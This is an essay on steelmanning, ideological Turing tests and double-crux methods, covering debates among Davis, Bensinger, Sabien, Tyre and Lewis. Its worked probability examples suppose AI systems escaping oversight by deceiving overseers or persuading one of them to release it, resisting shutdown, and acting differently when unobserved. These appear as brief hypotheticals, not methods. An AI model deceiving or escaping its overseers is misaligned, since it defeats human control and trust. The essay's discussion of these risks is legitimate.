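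A reader commenting on Davis's post asked how anyone could steelman an idea without first understanding it. Davis conceded that people who would do very badly on an ideological Turing test should say "I don't get it" instead of attempting a steelman. But he added that understanding comes in degrees, and that ordinary reading comprehension is usually enough to get something useful out of what a person wrote.

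Another commenter explained how that can fail. Suppose a person holds a position for five reasons. They omit the first because it seems too obvious, and the fourth and fifth because those are subtle and the post is already long. A reader sees only the second and third, slightly misunderstands both, and improves them. If the position depended on just one of the five reasons, each equally likely, the reader would miss it three times in five. The real odds may be worse, because what seems too obvious to mention is often what the other side would dispute. The dinner guest, for example, never said that machines have no will, and presumably saw no need to.

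The Effective Altruism Forum post *In favor of steelmanning* gives a better defense by accepting the premise. It treats a steelman as the strongest version of a view *according to the steelmanner*, who is trying to improve their own understanding of the world. If the other person dislikes the result, the steelmanner may have more to learn from them, but nothing has gone wrong.

### It condescends

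Edward Clint made this complaint most forcefully, writing in the Skeptic Ink essay that steelmanners presume to tell people the correct version of their own argument. He said they assume that their opponent is inferior and that they can rank the arguments for a position from best to worst. Clint thought nobody could know that ranking before the exchange was over, since an argument that looks weak may prove strong when you try to refute it. He also asked why the other person needs to be there if the critic chooses which argument to answer.

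Yudkowsky thought steelmanning was out of place in a conversation with someone you respect, and that it usually indicates you take the other person to be "as hapless as the media". He considered it useful for someone who knows quantum mechanics only from the wellness author Deepak Chopra and wonders whether a sensible version exists. He also recommended it to people who might otherwise dismiss artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) because a journalist had explained it badly.

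Davis wrote that he would be delighted if a critic fixed a flaw in his argument before replying, and asked "Why would I object?" Many people do object, and he suggested this is because most disagreements are "disguised conflicts". People in a conflict have good reason to be suspicious when the other side rewrites their case.

The Forum writer suggested treating a steelman as "a fanfiction of your idea". Fan fiction writers borrow someone else's characters without claiming to speak for the author or to have improved on the original. This addresses most of Clint's complaint, which was about what people say directly to each other. Clint also recommended writing a devil's advocate case alone, as training for real arguments.

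### It lets the critic avoid learning anything

Critics who believe they have already answered the best version of a view have little reason to listen to the people who hold it. Yudkowsky warned that if those people have a good argument, the critic's steelman will usually be weaker than their actual argument.

A commenter under the post on insidious steelmanning described some informal evidence. The philosopher Peter Boghossian has asked two people on opposite sides of an issue to each write down their best reason and then guess what the other wrote. The guess is usually wrong. Boghossian then asks the other person whether the guess is better than their own reason, and the commenter could not remember anyone saying yes. This is one viewer's memory, and people tend to prefer their own reasons, so it is better evidence that the guesses were inaccurate than that they were worse than the actual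 reasons.

Davis drew the opposite lesson about learning. He argued that he learns nothing by rebutting a bad criticism of his ideas as it stands, but that repairing it first may expose a real weakness in them. He also refused to make critics pass an ideological Turing test first, because that would make it harder for them to tell him about his mistakes. He could not pass one for Islam or extrasensory perception himself, and did not think he should spend the time to learn. These are good arguments against *requiring* critics to pass the test. An outsider with one sound objection to a plan for controlling AI should not have to master the planner's whole outlook before raising it.

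The example in *In favor of steelmanning* shows a benefit of steelmanning and a limit to it. The writer imagines being sad, not liking dogs much, and hearing from a friend that they should get one. The friend talks mostly about how joyful dogs are, which does not persuade the writer, but also mentions that a dog makes the house feel less empty. The writer realizes that a cat would do the same. This teaches the writer something valuable about loneliness but nothing about dogs. If the writer was wrong to dislike dogs, steelmanning has helped them stay wrong. To find that out, they would have to take seriously the friend's claim that dogs are joyful, which they found least convincing.

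Although defending steelmanning, the writer admitted to often stopping at the steelman because passing the ideological Turing test is harder, and suspected that more effort on the test would bring more knowledge overall. This admission supports the critics. People can learn a lot from steelmanning, but they can also do it without leaving their own point of view, and many will because it is easier.

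### How much disagreement is left once the purpose is fixed

Nobody in this dispute recommends steelmanning as a way to learn what someone thinks. Davis accepts the ideological Turing test as a check that two people are not talking past each other, and would be alarmed if he got no better at it after debating a believer. The Forum writer recommends focusing on the test during a conversation and building steelmen afterwards.

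Nearly everyone accepts steelmanning when the aim is to learn what is true. Bensinger's list of good norms includes using steelmen "to help you think outside the box", and Clint allows them as a private exercise. According to the LessWrong post *Steelman as the inverse of the Intellectual Turing Test*, they help people use ideas they would otherwise avoid because the source looks bad. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Steelmanning" and Interpretive Charity*, a law professor explained that lawyers similarly must understand the strongest arguments against their own side, and that many fail by insisting that those arguments all happen to be bad.

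The debate about AI risk offers a particular reason to steelman skeptics. People who find the first arguments for the risk convincing are more likely to read the rest, so those who know the arguments best may be mostly those who were easiest to persuade. A sensible skeptic may then state a sound objection clumsily because they never read the standard replies. Someone who knows those replies can rebuild the objection to take account of them. They could also pay skeptics to read the arguments properly and answer for themselves, which costs more but avoids Brennan's problem.

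The two sides differ more over keeping a conversation going. A commenter told Davis that restating a person's view earns their goodwill, and that even a little antipathy makes people waste time proving each other wrong. Davis answered that if the test works by making people cooperative, its advocates shouldn't recommend it as a way of reasoning. Others thought Davis was badly mistaken, because emotions often determine how much two people can learn from each other. Davis is right that a technique can make people friendlier without making them more accurate. But someone who has stopped listening learns nothing, so the goodwill is worth having whether the test is described as a way of reasoning or a way of making people cooperative.

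Bensinger shares the worry about mixing friendliness with accuracy, but applies it mainly to calls for charity. He considers "charity" a worse word than "steelmanning", because people who say they are steelmanning at least admit to changing the argument. Someone who asks for charity might want a friendlier tone or a more accurate reading, and people can dismiss almost any criticism by calling it uncharitable. He concedes that the vagueness can help people back down without losing face.

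Davis and Bensinger still disagree about what people should do by default. Davis thinks that needing the ideological Turing test is a sign that a conversation has gone wrong, while Bensinger wants people to attempt it routinely. Davis does call the test "a crucial remedy" for people who make an argument worse while thinking they are improving it, but those people don't know they need it. If misunderstanding is common and hard to notice in oneself, everyone should check for it by default, but if it is rare, Davis is right that checking wastes time.

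### Experiments on stating an opponent's view

Psychologists have measured how well people can write as their opponents. Econlib describes an experiment, published in 1972, in which Robyn Dawes and two colleagues asked students who supported the Vietnam War ("hawks") and students who opposed it ("doves") to write statements that a typical hawk and a typical dove on campus would endorse. A second group of students then said whether they agreed with the statements for their own side. Hawks rejected more of the hawk statements when doves had written them, and doves rejected more of the dove statements when hawks had written them.

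Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, found better understanding in Britain. They recruited 1,200 people from both sides of the debates over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Of these, 600 wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Other participants rated how strongly they agreed with each reason. A reason written on an opponent's behalf passed if people who held the opposing view agreed with it at least as much as with reasons from their own side.

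The researchers found high levels of mutual understanding on all three issues. Product on Purpose's *Ideological Turing Test*, a digest of the research, reports pass rates of 54 to 71 percent, but its count of raters differs from the paper's, so these rates may also be inexact. Roughly half would pass if impostors wrote as well as real believers and the bar was the believers' average. The people who passed were also less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational, but this correlation doesn't show that practising the test makes anyone more open-minded.

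The American experiment in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* was closer to Caplan's original idea, because readers had to spot the impostors. In 2019 the researchers asked 902 Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words on why they belonged to a party, and assigned half of them to lie. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed them. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and earned money for telling real from fake. Readers did no better than chance, even with statements supposedly from their own party. Strong partisans were as good at faking as moderates.

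These results partly support Davis. On familiar issues, most people seem to know what the other side says without any special exercise. But the writers' predictions of how many readers they would convince were unrelated to the actual numbers. This supports Bensinger, because people who can't tell whether they have understood an opponent need somebody else to check.

The tests in both recent experiments were also fairly easy to pass. Nobody could ask the writers a follow-up question, and a bland reason may win agreement without being anyone's real reason. One computer model told real party statements from fake ones about 70 percent of the time, so the fakes differed in ways that readers missed. Experimental History also mentions a study by Mike Yeomans in which people pretended poorly to support or oppose ObamaCare, and suggests that the choice of issue may explain the different results.

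None of these experiments concerned AI. Americans hear what Democrats and Republicans think almost every day, and can repeat it whether or not they understand the reasons. Few people hear a researcher explain in detail why a planning system might or might not resist being switched off, so more of them would probably fail a similar test about AI. The experiments also didn't compare the two norms, because no participants tried to improve an opponent's argument. To compare them, researchers could give people an unfamiliar argument about AI, ask half of them to restate it until its author was satisfied and the other half to strengthen it, and then test which group became better at finding mistakes in their own views.

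## Cruxes and double cruxes

Someone who can state an opponent's view well enough to pass an ideological Turing test may still not know what their disagreement depends on. If the opponent has ten reasons, both people might accept eight of them, and the ninth might make no difference to either. The tenth may be what rationalists call a crux, a claim you couldn't change your mind about without also changing your mind about the question in dispute. A double crux is a claim that the two people disagree about and that is a crux for both.

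### Definitions for yes-or-no beliefs

In the essay on CFAR's site, Sabien starts with two people, one of whom believes a claim A while the other believes that A is false. They look for a second claim, B, that meets three conditions:

1. They also disagree about B. The person who believes A thinks B is true, and the partner thinks it is false.
2. B is crucial to the first person's belief in A. Finding out that B is false would be enough to make them give up A.
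3. The falsehood of B is crucial to the partner's rejection of A. Finding out that B is true would be enough to make the partner accept A.

In Sabien's example, A is "middle school students should wear uniforms". B might be that uniforms smooth out class distinctions by making it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. An opponent who calls this "optimistic bullshit" meets the first condition. The other two conditions depend on what else each person cares about. A supporter who mainly wants students to look tidy would still support uniforms if B were false, and an opponent who mainly objects to the cost would still oppose them if B were true.

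If all three conditions hold, the two people will agree about A once they learn whether B is true. If B is true, the partner accepts A, which the first person already believed. If B is false, the first person gives up A, which the partner already rejected.

Sabien concluded that both people then accept two if-then statements, "if B, then A" and "if not B, then not A". The conditions don't quite guarantee this, because the second condition commits the first person only to "if not B, then not A", and the third commits the partner only to "if B, then A". In *A taxonomy of Cruxes*, Tyre illustrates what he calls a monodirectional crux with a business owner who would drop a project on learning that it would bankrupt the company. Learning that it wouldn't is no reason, by itself, to go ahead. A single-issue voter has a bidirectional crux, because one claim decides the vote whether it turns out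 true or false. Two people can form a double crux from monodirectional cruxes, as long as each would change sides on A after changing sides on B.

Sabien's handbook version has a looser definition, in which B only needs "the potential to influence either of you to change your mind about A". Almost any relevant claim has some potential to do that, so the degree of potential influence matters.

### Definitions for credences

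Many people who argue about AI risk neither believe nor disbelieve the main claims outright. They hold them with some credence between 0 and 1. To work out how much B matters to such a person, you need their credence in B and two conditional credences: P(A|B), their credence in A supposing that B is true, and P(A|not B), their credence in A supposing that B is false. If the person is consistent, these determine their present credence in A:

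P(A) = P(B) × P(A|B) + P(not B) × P(A|not B)

The further apart the two conditional credences are, the more B matters. If they are equal, B is irrelevant to A for that person. Being a crux is therefore a matter of degree. *CruxBench* (2026), a test for language models, scores a crux by how far its answer moves the price on a prediction market.

Sabien's conditions apply to credences if "believes" means "has a credence above 0.5". B is a double crux if the two people have credences on opposite sides of 0.5 for both A and B, and each would switch sides on A after learning that they were wrong about B. In the ideal case, they also have the same conditional credences in A given B and given not-B, so learning whether B is true would give them the same credence in A.

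### A worked example

Let A be "AI smarter than its overseers will escape their control", and let B be "honesty learned in training fails as capability grows". Developers train AI systems to report truthfully on what they are doing. If B is true, that training stops working at some point, and the overseers can no longer rely on what a system tells them. Three people have these credences:

| Person | B | A if B is true | A if B is false | A now |
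|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 |
| Tom | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Ruth | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.085 |

Maya's credence in A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and Tom's is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. The whole 0.42 gap comes from their different credences in B. Both would move to 0.9 if they found out that B is true, and to 0.3 if they found out that it is false. Either way they would agree, though neither would be certain about A.

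Before they learn whether B is true, each expects the other's probability to move, on average, to their own current one. Maya, who thinks B is probably true, expects Tom to rise to 0.78, and Tom expects Maya to fall to 0.36. Both therefore have a reason to want the question investigated, provided they trust the investigation.

But an investigation seldom settles a claim like B. Suppose an experiment finds that honesty training works less well on larger models, and that this result is four times as likely if B is true as if B is false. Maya's credence in B should rise from 0.8 to 0.94, and Tom's from 0.1 to 0.31. Their credences in A become 0.86 and 0.48. Maya and Tom are still 0.38 apart on A, even though they had a perfect double crux, got relevant evidence and responded to it correctly.

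A third person, Ruth, agrees with Tom about B but thinks AI would probably stay under control even if honesty training failed, perhaps because its operators would notice what it was doing and cut the power. Her credence in A is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.085, which is 0.695 below Maya's. If B is true, Maya moves to 0.9 and Ruth to 0.4, leaving a gap of 0.5. If B is false, they move to 0.3 and 0.05, leaving a gap of 0.25. Ruth would think A more likely false than true in both cases, so B is not a double crux for her and Maya. They would do better to ask why they differ so much about what happens if honesty training fails. "Operators would notice a dishonest system in time to stop it" might be a double crux for that question.

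B could still be a double crux for a decision. Suppose Maya and Ruth sit on a committee that must decide whether to halt the training of a new system, and each would vote to halt if her credence in A were above 0.35. Maya would now vote to halt and Ruth would not. Both would vote to halt if they learned that B was true, and to continue if they learned that it was false. The committee could then act, even though Maya and Ruth would still be far apart about A.

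### CFAR's five steps

The procedure that CFAR taught has five steps:

1. **Find a disagreement.** One person may believe something that the other rejects, or they may hold the same belief with different confidence, such as 60 and 90 percent.
2. **Operationalize it.** They define their terms and restate the claim as one that an observation or a decision could settle.
3. **Seek double cruxes.** Each person can list their own cruxes and then compare lists. They can also search together, giving their reasons aloud and saying what it would take to make them stop believing.
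4. **Resonate.** They imagine that B is true and then that it is false, and notice whether their view of A really changes.
5. **Repeat.** They treat B as a new disagreement and look for a double crux beneath it, until they reach something they can research or test.

For the second step, Sabien suggests replacing "Steve should be more sociable" with "Steve should've said hello to us when he got off the elevator yesterday". Likewise, two people who can't agree on whether research matters more than advertising can discuss how to divide their next $10,000. Maya and Tom might define "escape control" as a system continuing to run for a week after its developers try to shut it down.

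Many disputes end at this point because the two people discover that they meant different things. Tyre, in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, guesses that this happens about half the time, and attributes about 60 percent of the method's power to being specific. Tyre also warns that if two people agree about every specific case but still have different attitudes to the general question, they have probably missed something.

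Sabien considered the third step the weakest part of CFAR's teaching, and admitted that the search for cruxes involved "some form of magic" that the staff had not worked out. The essay does suggest that a person who can't say why they favor uniforms describe the better school they imagine, and work back from the description to their reasons. It also advises both people to write down their own cruxes before hearing the other's, because otherwise they may adopt whatever the other person mentions first.

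The fourth step is meant to catch cruxes that sound right but would not change anyone's mind. Sabien imagines someone who says uniforms would cut bullying by half, then pauses and realizes they don't believe it, although they do expect some reduction in overt bullying. Without this check, people can concede every factual point and still doubt the conclusion, as the member of the Chicago meetup did when discussing freezing the dead.

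CFAR's description leaves out a drawback of repeating the search. Suppose Maya and Tom look for a double crux beneath B and find C, a claim about how current models behave when they seem to think nobody is watching. Suppose also that C moves their credence in B as much as B moves their credence in A, so the range at each link is 0.6. If C bears on A only through B, it moves their credence in A by at most 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. After one more such link, the range is about 0.22. A long chain may therefore end in a claim that they can easily test but that barely changes their credence in A.

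A chain of cruxes can also fail to reach outside evidence. A reader of Sabien's handbook version had watched rationalists argue about something comparable to whether a surgeon was cutting a patient correctly, though none of them knew any medicine. They kept searching their existing beliefs for a crux when they could have opened a textbook. Maya and Tom could make the same mistake by comparing intuitions about honesty training without reading any experiments on it.

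### Prerequisites, and the strong and weak versions

Sabien lists four things that people need before any of this will work:

- **Epistemic humility:** being able to think "I might be the one who's wrong", and to imagine what the world would be like in that case.
- **Good faith:** assuming that other people have reasons for their beliefs, and that you would believe much the same if you had had their experiences.
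- **Confidence in objective truth:** the conviction that almost any well-defined question has an answer, even if nobody can find it. For example, some exact number of grasshoppers is alive right now.
- **Curiosity:** wanting to know the truth, or at least wanting to know how the other person sees it.

CFAR gave lectures on the first two at its workshops and hoped that participants would pick up the others from the people around them.

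The handbook defends assuming good faith with an analogy to a bag of marbles, 70 percent black and 30 percent white. The best way to predict the next ten draws is to guess black every time, which is right 70 percent of the time. People tend to include a few whites because the result looks more realistic, but guessing white at random on 30 percent of draws lowers their accuracy to 58 percent. Sabien argues that since most people are mostly good, you will misjudge the fewest people by assuming good faith unless you have clear evidence against it.

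The marble argument works if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Wrongly suspecting an honest colleague may lose you a useful conversation, whereas trusting a company that is hiding its safety test results could do much more harm. The argument is therefore better suited to a private talk between colleagues than to judging what powerful organizations report about themselves.

Sabien distinguishes a strong version of double crux, in which both people have agreed to use the method, from a weak version, in which only one of them knows it. The advice for the weak version is to approach the other person with the sincere question "What do you see that I don't?", since people can tell when curiosity is faked. The person who knows the method should also be the first to reveal their uncertainties and say what would prove them wrong.

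Tyre is less strict about the prerequisites, and thinks people can have a productive conversation even when they are defensive or emotional, as long as somebody has the skill to handle it. One person can paraphrase, ask for specifics and look for their own cruxes without the other's cooperation, but the full search for a shared crux is much harder that way.

### Tyre's four moves

Tyre came to reject the five steps as a script and to see them as an early attempt to list moves that might help. In Tyre's experience, people sometimes find double cruxes by writing separate lists and comparing them, but more often one person makes a point and the other checks whether it would change their own mind.

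An experiment on language models suggests why listing cruxes in advance is difficult. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had a model forecast the same event several times, then looked for factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed. They also asked the model to predict these questions beforehand. Its predictions overlapped with the actual ones less than a random shuffle would have. For a basketball game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one of the predicted questions was whether free throws would be decisive, while one of the actual questions was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

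The model had every report that its basketball forecasts drew on, so missing information does not explain the failure. People may know their own minds better than a model can predict its own forecasts, but they can easily make the same mistake. Free throws matter in basketball, but they can't explain why two people disagree if both expect the same number to go in.

*The Basic Double Crux pattern* therefore starts from a single point that one person has made. Tyre describes the pattern with a facilitator, who makes four moves:

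1. Check that you have understood the first person's point.
2. Ask the first person whether it is a crux: if the point were false, would they change their mind?
3. Ask the second person whether they think the point is true.
4. Ask the second person whether it is a crux for them too: if the point *were* true, would they change their mind?

In Tyre's deliberately silly example, Barbra thinks nobody should drink tea because it causes cancer, and would have no objection if it didn't. Alex thinks the cancer claim is crazy but would turn against tea if it were true. Whether tea causes cancer is their double crux, and they can now start again with that question.

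The pattern requires the answers yes, yes, no and yes, but real conversations often produce different answers. If the facilitator took Maya's claim about honesty to Tom, all four answers would fit. If the facilitator took it to Ruth instead, the last answer would be no, because she would become more worried but still expect people to stay in control. The facilitator would then have to find out what else Ruth is relying on.

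Each move can take 15 minutes. People tend to take many paragraphs to make a point, and the facilitator has to reduce these to a sentence or a short story that the speaker accepts enthusiastically. As a rule of thumb, Tyre begins with whoever is making the more positive claim, which here would be Maya. Tyre recommends having a third person steer almost any difficult conversation, because the other two need all their attention for the subject. Sabien's essay had already described a three-person version, in which whoever is saying least tries to work out how the other two are talking past each other.

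One commenter under Tyre's essay doubted that people would answer the second and fourth questions at all. The commenter argued that most people, if asked what they would think if vaccines caused autism, reply that vaccines don't, and that people who believe vaccines do cause autism are just as unwilling to imagine being wrong. Another commenter suggested replacing tea with artificial general intelligence and cancer with existential risk to see how unreasonable the supposedly reasonable people could be.

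Tyre agreed that this is a real difficulty, but thought people often avoid such questions for good reason. In a conversation about the Black Lives Matter protests, Tyre had asked whether the other person would feel differently if the movement had the wrong strategy for changing society. The discussion drifted from the question twice. When Tyre pointed this out, they worked out that the other person also valued the protests as an expression of pain, whatever they achieved. The strategy was therefore not a crux on its own, and a quick yes would have been inaccurate. Tyre called this "easy mode" because the two knew and trusted each other and the other person had practiced similar techniques.

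### Kinds of crux

Some beliefs change only when a person changes their mind about several claims. Tyre calls these claims conjunctive cruxes. One man told Tyre that he would sign up for cryonics (having your body frozen in the hope of later revival) if it cost about $50 a month and the people involved were the sort he wanted to be associated with, but neither change would have been enough alone.

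Someone with two separate reasons to fear the same outcome may still expect it after one of them is refuted. Suppose they think an AI could escape control either by deceiving its overseers or by persuading one of them to release it, and they give each route an independent 0.6 chance of success. Their credence that it will escape is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. If you prove to them that deception would fail, their credence falls only to 0.6, and they still believe it will escape. You would have to rule out both routes to change their mind.

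Tyre thinks two-part cruxes are common, three-part ones less common and ten-part ones implausible, because few people can keep ten considerations in mind at once. When someone gives a long list, Tyre suspects that the items share an assumption, which may be the real crux. Both escape routes, for example, assume that the AI has some reason to escape. Critics such as Gregory Lewis doubt that beliefs about hard questions usually depend on so few claims. Sabien also allowed for messier cases, such as a belief with eight "co-cruxes" of which any five would be enough, and advised people in such cases to say so and carry on as best they can.

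Judged only by the conditional probabilities, the best possible double crux is the original question in different words. If B were "overseers will lose control of AI more capable than they are", everyone would have P(A|B) = 1 and P(A|not B) = 0, so settling B would end any disagreement about A. But B would be exactly as hard to settle as A. The pair in Tyre's training session had roughly this problem when they reduced the harm done by advertising to how bad the bad parts were. Sabien wanted B to be more concrete than A and easier to investigate, which the probabilities don't measure. The participant who reported the advertising case thought the pair should have found several cruxes and continued with the most substantive one.

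Novices occasionally make a different mistake, which is to propose a crux that neither side believes. Tyre's example is "school uniforms eat people". Almost any supporter of uniforms would change their mind if this were true, but their opponents don't believe it either, so it fails Sabien's first condition and can't explain why the two sides disagree. Tyre calls this a pseudo-crux. In a debate about AI risk, "AI has already secretly killed millions of people" would be another.

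Tyre also separates the claims that caused a belief from claims that are only evidence about it. If you oppose uniforms because you think they stifle creativity, your belief about creativity is a causal crux. People can find their causal cruxes by asking why they believe something, and their evidential cruxes by asking what they could observe that would change their mind. One participant in the argument about advertising gave an evidential crux when he said he would reconsider if he found that beer commercials did more good than harm. He hadn't formed his view by studying beer commercials, but he thought they were an especially clear case, so if he was wrong about them he would expect to be wrong about other advertising.

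In both cases, learning that you were wrong about B should make you doubt A, but it leaves you in a different position afterward. A commenter under Tyre's essay distinguished three possibilities:

- You believed A because of B. Your reason for believing A has gone, so it makes sense to give it up.
- You believed B because of A. You now have evidence against A, but your original reason for believing it still stands, and you will probably be confused.
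- Something else made you believe both. You know that you have gone wrong somewhere, but not where.

Suppose someone fears AI because of a general argument that a capable system will resist being shut down, and so predicts that tests will show such resistance by 2030. If the tests show no resistance, they should become less worried. But they still have the argument, and may decide that the systems were too weak or the tests too easy. Tyre doesn't think evidential cruxes fail much more often than causal ones, since people who settle a causal crux also discover that they left something out. In both cases, Tyre would add the missing condition and try again.

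Evidential cruxes may be the best that people can find when one side distrusts the other's arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, skeptics were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments but would change their views if evaluators found dangerous capabilities in real systems.

### The ideal case and a public argument about AI risk

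Tyre thinks double crux works best when two people have to make a real decision together, cannot go their separate ways, and both have strong gut feelings about the answer. It also takes time, and Tyre usually set aside at least four hours.

A public argument about AI risk usually involves far more than two people. Tyre does not consider a three-way double crux feasible, and recommends that two people finish first and one of them then talk to the third. Even when people work in pairs, Tyre doubts that the method can coordinate more than about six of them. Maya might have one double crux with Tom and another with Ruth, and their readers could have different conditional credences from all three. A claim that would settle the matter for both speakers might not change the minds of most of their audience.

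The speakers rarely have to decide anything together either. Maya and Ruth could use B to settle their vote because they had a proposal to vote on and similar thresholds for acting. Without a vote, they would have to settle A itself or leave it open. Governments and companies make decisions about AI, but usually neither of the people arguing is in charge of those decisions.

Public arguments about AI have plenty of strong intuitions. Tyre would have people start even from intuitions they don't trust. For example, two people might lean opposite ways on open borders but agree that they would need to study the economics before deciding. In private, they can admit that they don't trust these feelings and work out where they came from. Experts arguing in public have a reputation to protect, so they are more likely to offer the reasons that are easiest to defend, which may have little to do with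 why they hold the view.

Time is less of a problem in writing, since people can continue a debate for months. But a writer may spend days answering a misreading that the other person could have corrected in ten seconds. Tyre also notes that people's incentives shape what they believe. This is a particular problem in AI safety, where many experts work for the companies whose products they are discussing.

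Tyre's own work on disagreement mainly aimed to develop methods, perhaps for trained specialists, that would let people who work on existential risk resolve disagreements they could not otherwise resolve. Changing how whole communities argue was a secondary goal. CFAR's class lasted about an hour, and Tyre thought most participants left without the knack of finding double cruxes, which took about three hours to teach to one person. Tyre most wanted the class to spread the idea of a crux, which people can use without a partner.

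## Whether double cruxes exist for hard questions

Most of the disagreements that Tyre hoped to help resolve are about hard questions. In 2017 Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health, argued that people seldom have double cruxes on hard questions at all. His essay *Contra double crux*, published on LessWrong, makes five claims:

1. A careful person's belief about a hard question rests on many considerations, so it seldom has a crux.
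2. Double cruxes are much rarer still, because both people's beliefs would have to depend on the same claim.
3. A claim that would change one person's mind may leave the other's as it was.
4. How confident people are usually matters more than which side of 50 percent they are on.
5. The benefits people report come from good habits that the technique presupposes, such as being willing to change your mind.

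Lewis concluded that people should stop trying to fix the technique and look for something else. Tyre, who had worked on double crux more than anyone else at CFAR over the previous year, broadly agreed with the essay but thought cruxes were more common than Lewis believed.

### When many reasons come down to one

Lewis wrote that he had weighed many considerations to reach his views on whether God exists, whether Britain should raise its top rate of tax, and whether MIRI does good work. If someone convinced him that the evil in the world is no evidence against God, he would still be fairly skeptical, and a believer convinced that it is evidence might well keep believing. He thought it would be remarkable if his view and the believer's both depended on that one argument.

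To see when this is right, suppose Nora is judging whether a research institute does good work, and starts at even odds. The institute has published five results, each of which doubles her odds. Few outsiders use the results, and hardly any appeared in journals; each of these two facts halves her odds. Her odds are now 2⁵ × ½² = 8 to 1, or 89 percent. If one result proves worthless, her odds fall only to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. Four of the five would have to fail before she thought the institute probably did bad work, so no single result is a crux.

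But suppose all five results depend on one theorem, which Nora thinks is 90 percent likely to be sound. If it is sound, her credence in the institute is 89 percent. If it is wrong, all five results fail, leaving only the two unfavorable facts, and her odds are 1 to 4, or 20 percent. Her present credence is therefore 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.82. The theorem is a crux even though none of the individual results is.

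Tyre made this reply with an example from physics. Tyre has many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 meters per second squared, including textbooks, school experiments and trust in science generally. All of them would stop mattering if Tyre turned out to be on the moon, because they support that figure only for Earth. Tyre thought that many stubborn disagreements also depend on a background belief, which people overlook because each side takes its own for granted.

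In Lewis's experience, though, very good reasoners usually agree about which considerations matter and which side each one supports, but disagree about how much weight to give them. Suppose Omar knows everything Nora knows and also trusts the theorem, but each result multiplies his odds by only 1.1, so his credence is 29 percent. If Nora persuades him that one of the results is as impressive as she thinks, his credence rises to 42 percent and he still disagrees with her. They have no double crux among the results, the two facts or the theorem.

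They may still have a double crux if Omar rates all five results low for the same reason. Perhaps he thinks this kind of mathematics tells us little about real machines. If he changed his mind about that, he could go from 29 percent to 89. If he has a separate complaint about each result, they will need several conversations.

Tyre described a real conversation about open borders in which one person was amazed to learn that the other expected almost no increase in immigration. They settled that question with published statistics and a rough estimate. Tyre admitted that such cases might only seem common to someone looking for them. Tyre expected them most often when two people with similar goals are deciding on the spot what to do, which is quite different from a long-running dispute between experts.

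In replying to Lewis, Sabien also conceded that the average LessWrong member should get less from double crux than the average workshop participant, who weighs evidence less carefully. Most people, Sabien argued, believe something for one main reason and collect the others afterward, partly because twenty reasons impress people more than one. By the same reasoning, researchers who have spent years on AI risk should get less from double crux than either group.

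Lewis went further and argued that finding a crux should worry you. If careful people seldom let a disputed belief depend on one shaky claim, you may be giving that claim too much weight, and should ask whether experts also think the matter depends on it. Two people who share a crux may both be making this mistake, and could settle the crux, agree, and become more confident of something false. This is good advice, but it doesn't apply to every crux. If the five results do depend on the theorem, Nora is right to let her view depend on it too.

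### The bet about MIRI

Lewis illustrated his third claim with a bet he had made with Carl Shulman, who disagreed with him about whether MIRI was doing good research. They bet $1,000 at even odds, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. Shulman would win if Open Philanthropy's next review rated MIRI's research more favorably. Lewis expected that if he lost, he would change his mind substantially and view MIRI's work favorably. He thought Shulman might lose and still think well of MIRI because of other evidence.

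Lewis lost his bet with Shulman. He added a note to the comment where he had announced it, calling himself "wiser, albeit poorer". He had earlier complained that the people blogging about MIRI's latest result were its former staff or others already close to it, but the favorable opinion that decided the bet apparently came from an outsider. *Bet Payoff 1*, a post by someone who won a similar bet against Lewis, reports that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, about half its budget. The post attributes this largely to a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical uncertainty by an outside expert in machine learning. Logical uncertainty concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted. The bet described in the post gave Open Philanthropy two years to raise its opinion of MIRI, and it did so in four months.

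The outcome doesn't show whether Lewis was right about Shulman, who never had to find out how losing would affect him. It does support Tyre's view that single cruxes are very useful and that people can make progress without a shared one, because Lewis said in advance what would shift his view, and it then happened. But the bet was about a funder's opinion of the research, so someone who distrusted Open Philanthropy's judgment could have lost the same bet and learned little about MIRI.

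### Confidence and the 50 percent line

Lewis thought the difference between 51 percent and certainty is usually much more important than the difference between 49 and 51. He wrote that he probably disagreed more with a convinced atheist than with a doubter who leaned slightly toward belief in God. Sabien's essay allows people to look for cruxes behind different degrees of confidence, but Lewis replied that phrases like "somewhat confident" are too vague for this. He also argued that if any change in credence counts as changing your mind, every consideration becomes a crux.

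One defender answered that an approximate version of the method works well enough. A person with twelve reasons for ordering pizza, none of them decisive, can still work out which one would change the odds most if it were false. Lewis agreed that people should do this but denied that it was double crux, since the reason need not be a crux and nobody has to compare it with the other person's. He has a point about the name, but the advice is still sound.

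The objection also matters less when people have to act, because a committee like Maya and Ruth's only needs to know which side of its threshold each member is on. It matters more for two forecasters who both expect things to go well and disagree only about whether the risk of disaster is 1 percent or 30 percent.

Lewis proposed a test of whether the cruxes people name are real. He argued that if you would give up claim A on learning that B is false, then A cannot be true without B, so you should never be more confident of A than of B. Someone who is 90 percent sure that a tax rise would be bad, but only 60 percent sure that it would cause a recession, cannot consistently call the recession a crux. He offered odds of five to one that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by CFAR alumni, or by any similar group, would break this rule.

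The rule is too strict if giving up a belief means only that your confidence in it falls below 50 percent. Suppose you are 60 percent confident of B, and you would be 95 percent confident of A if B were true and 45 percent if B were false. Your confidence in A is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.75. You are more confident of A than of B, but you would stop believing A if you learned that B was false. Alumni could therefore break Lewis's rule and still have cruxes in Sabien's sense.

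### Whether the technique adds anything to good habits

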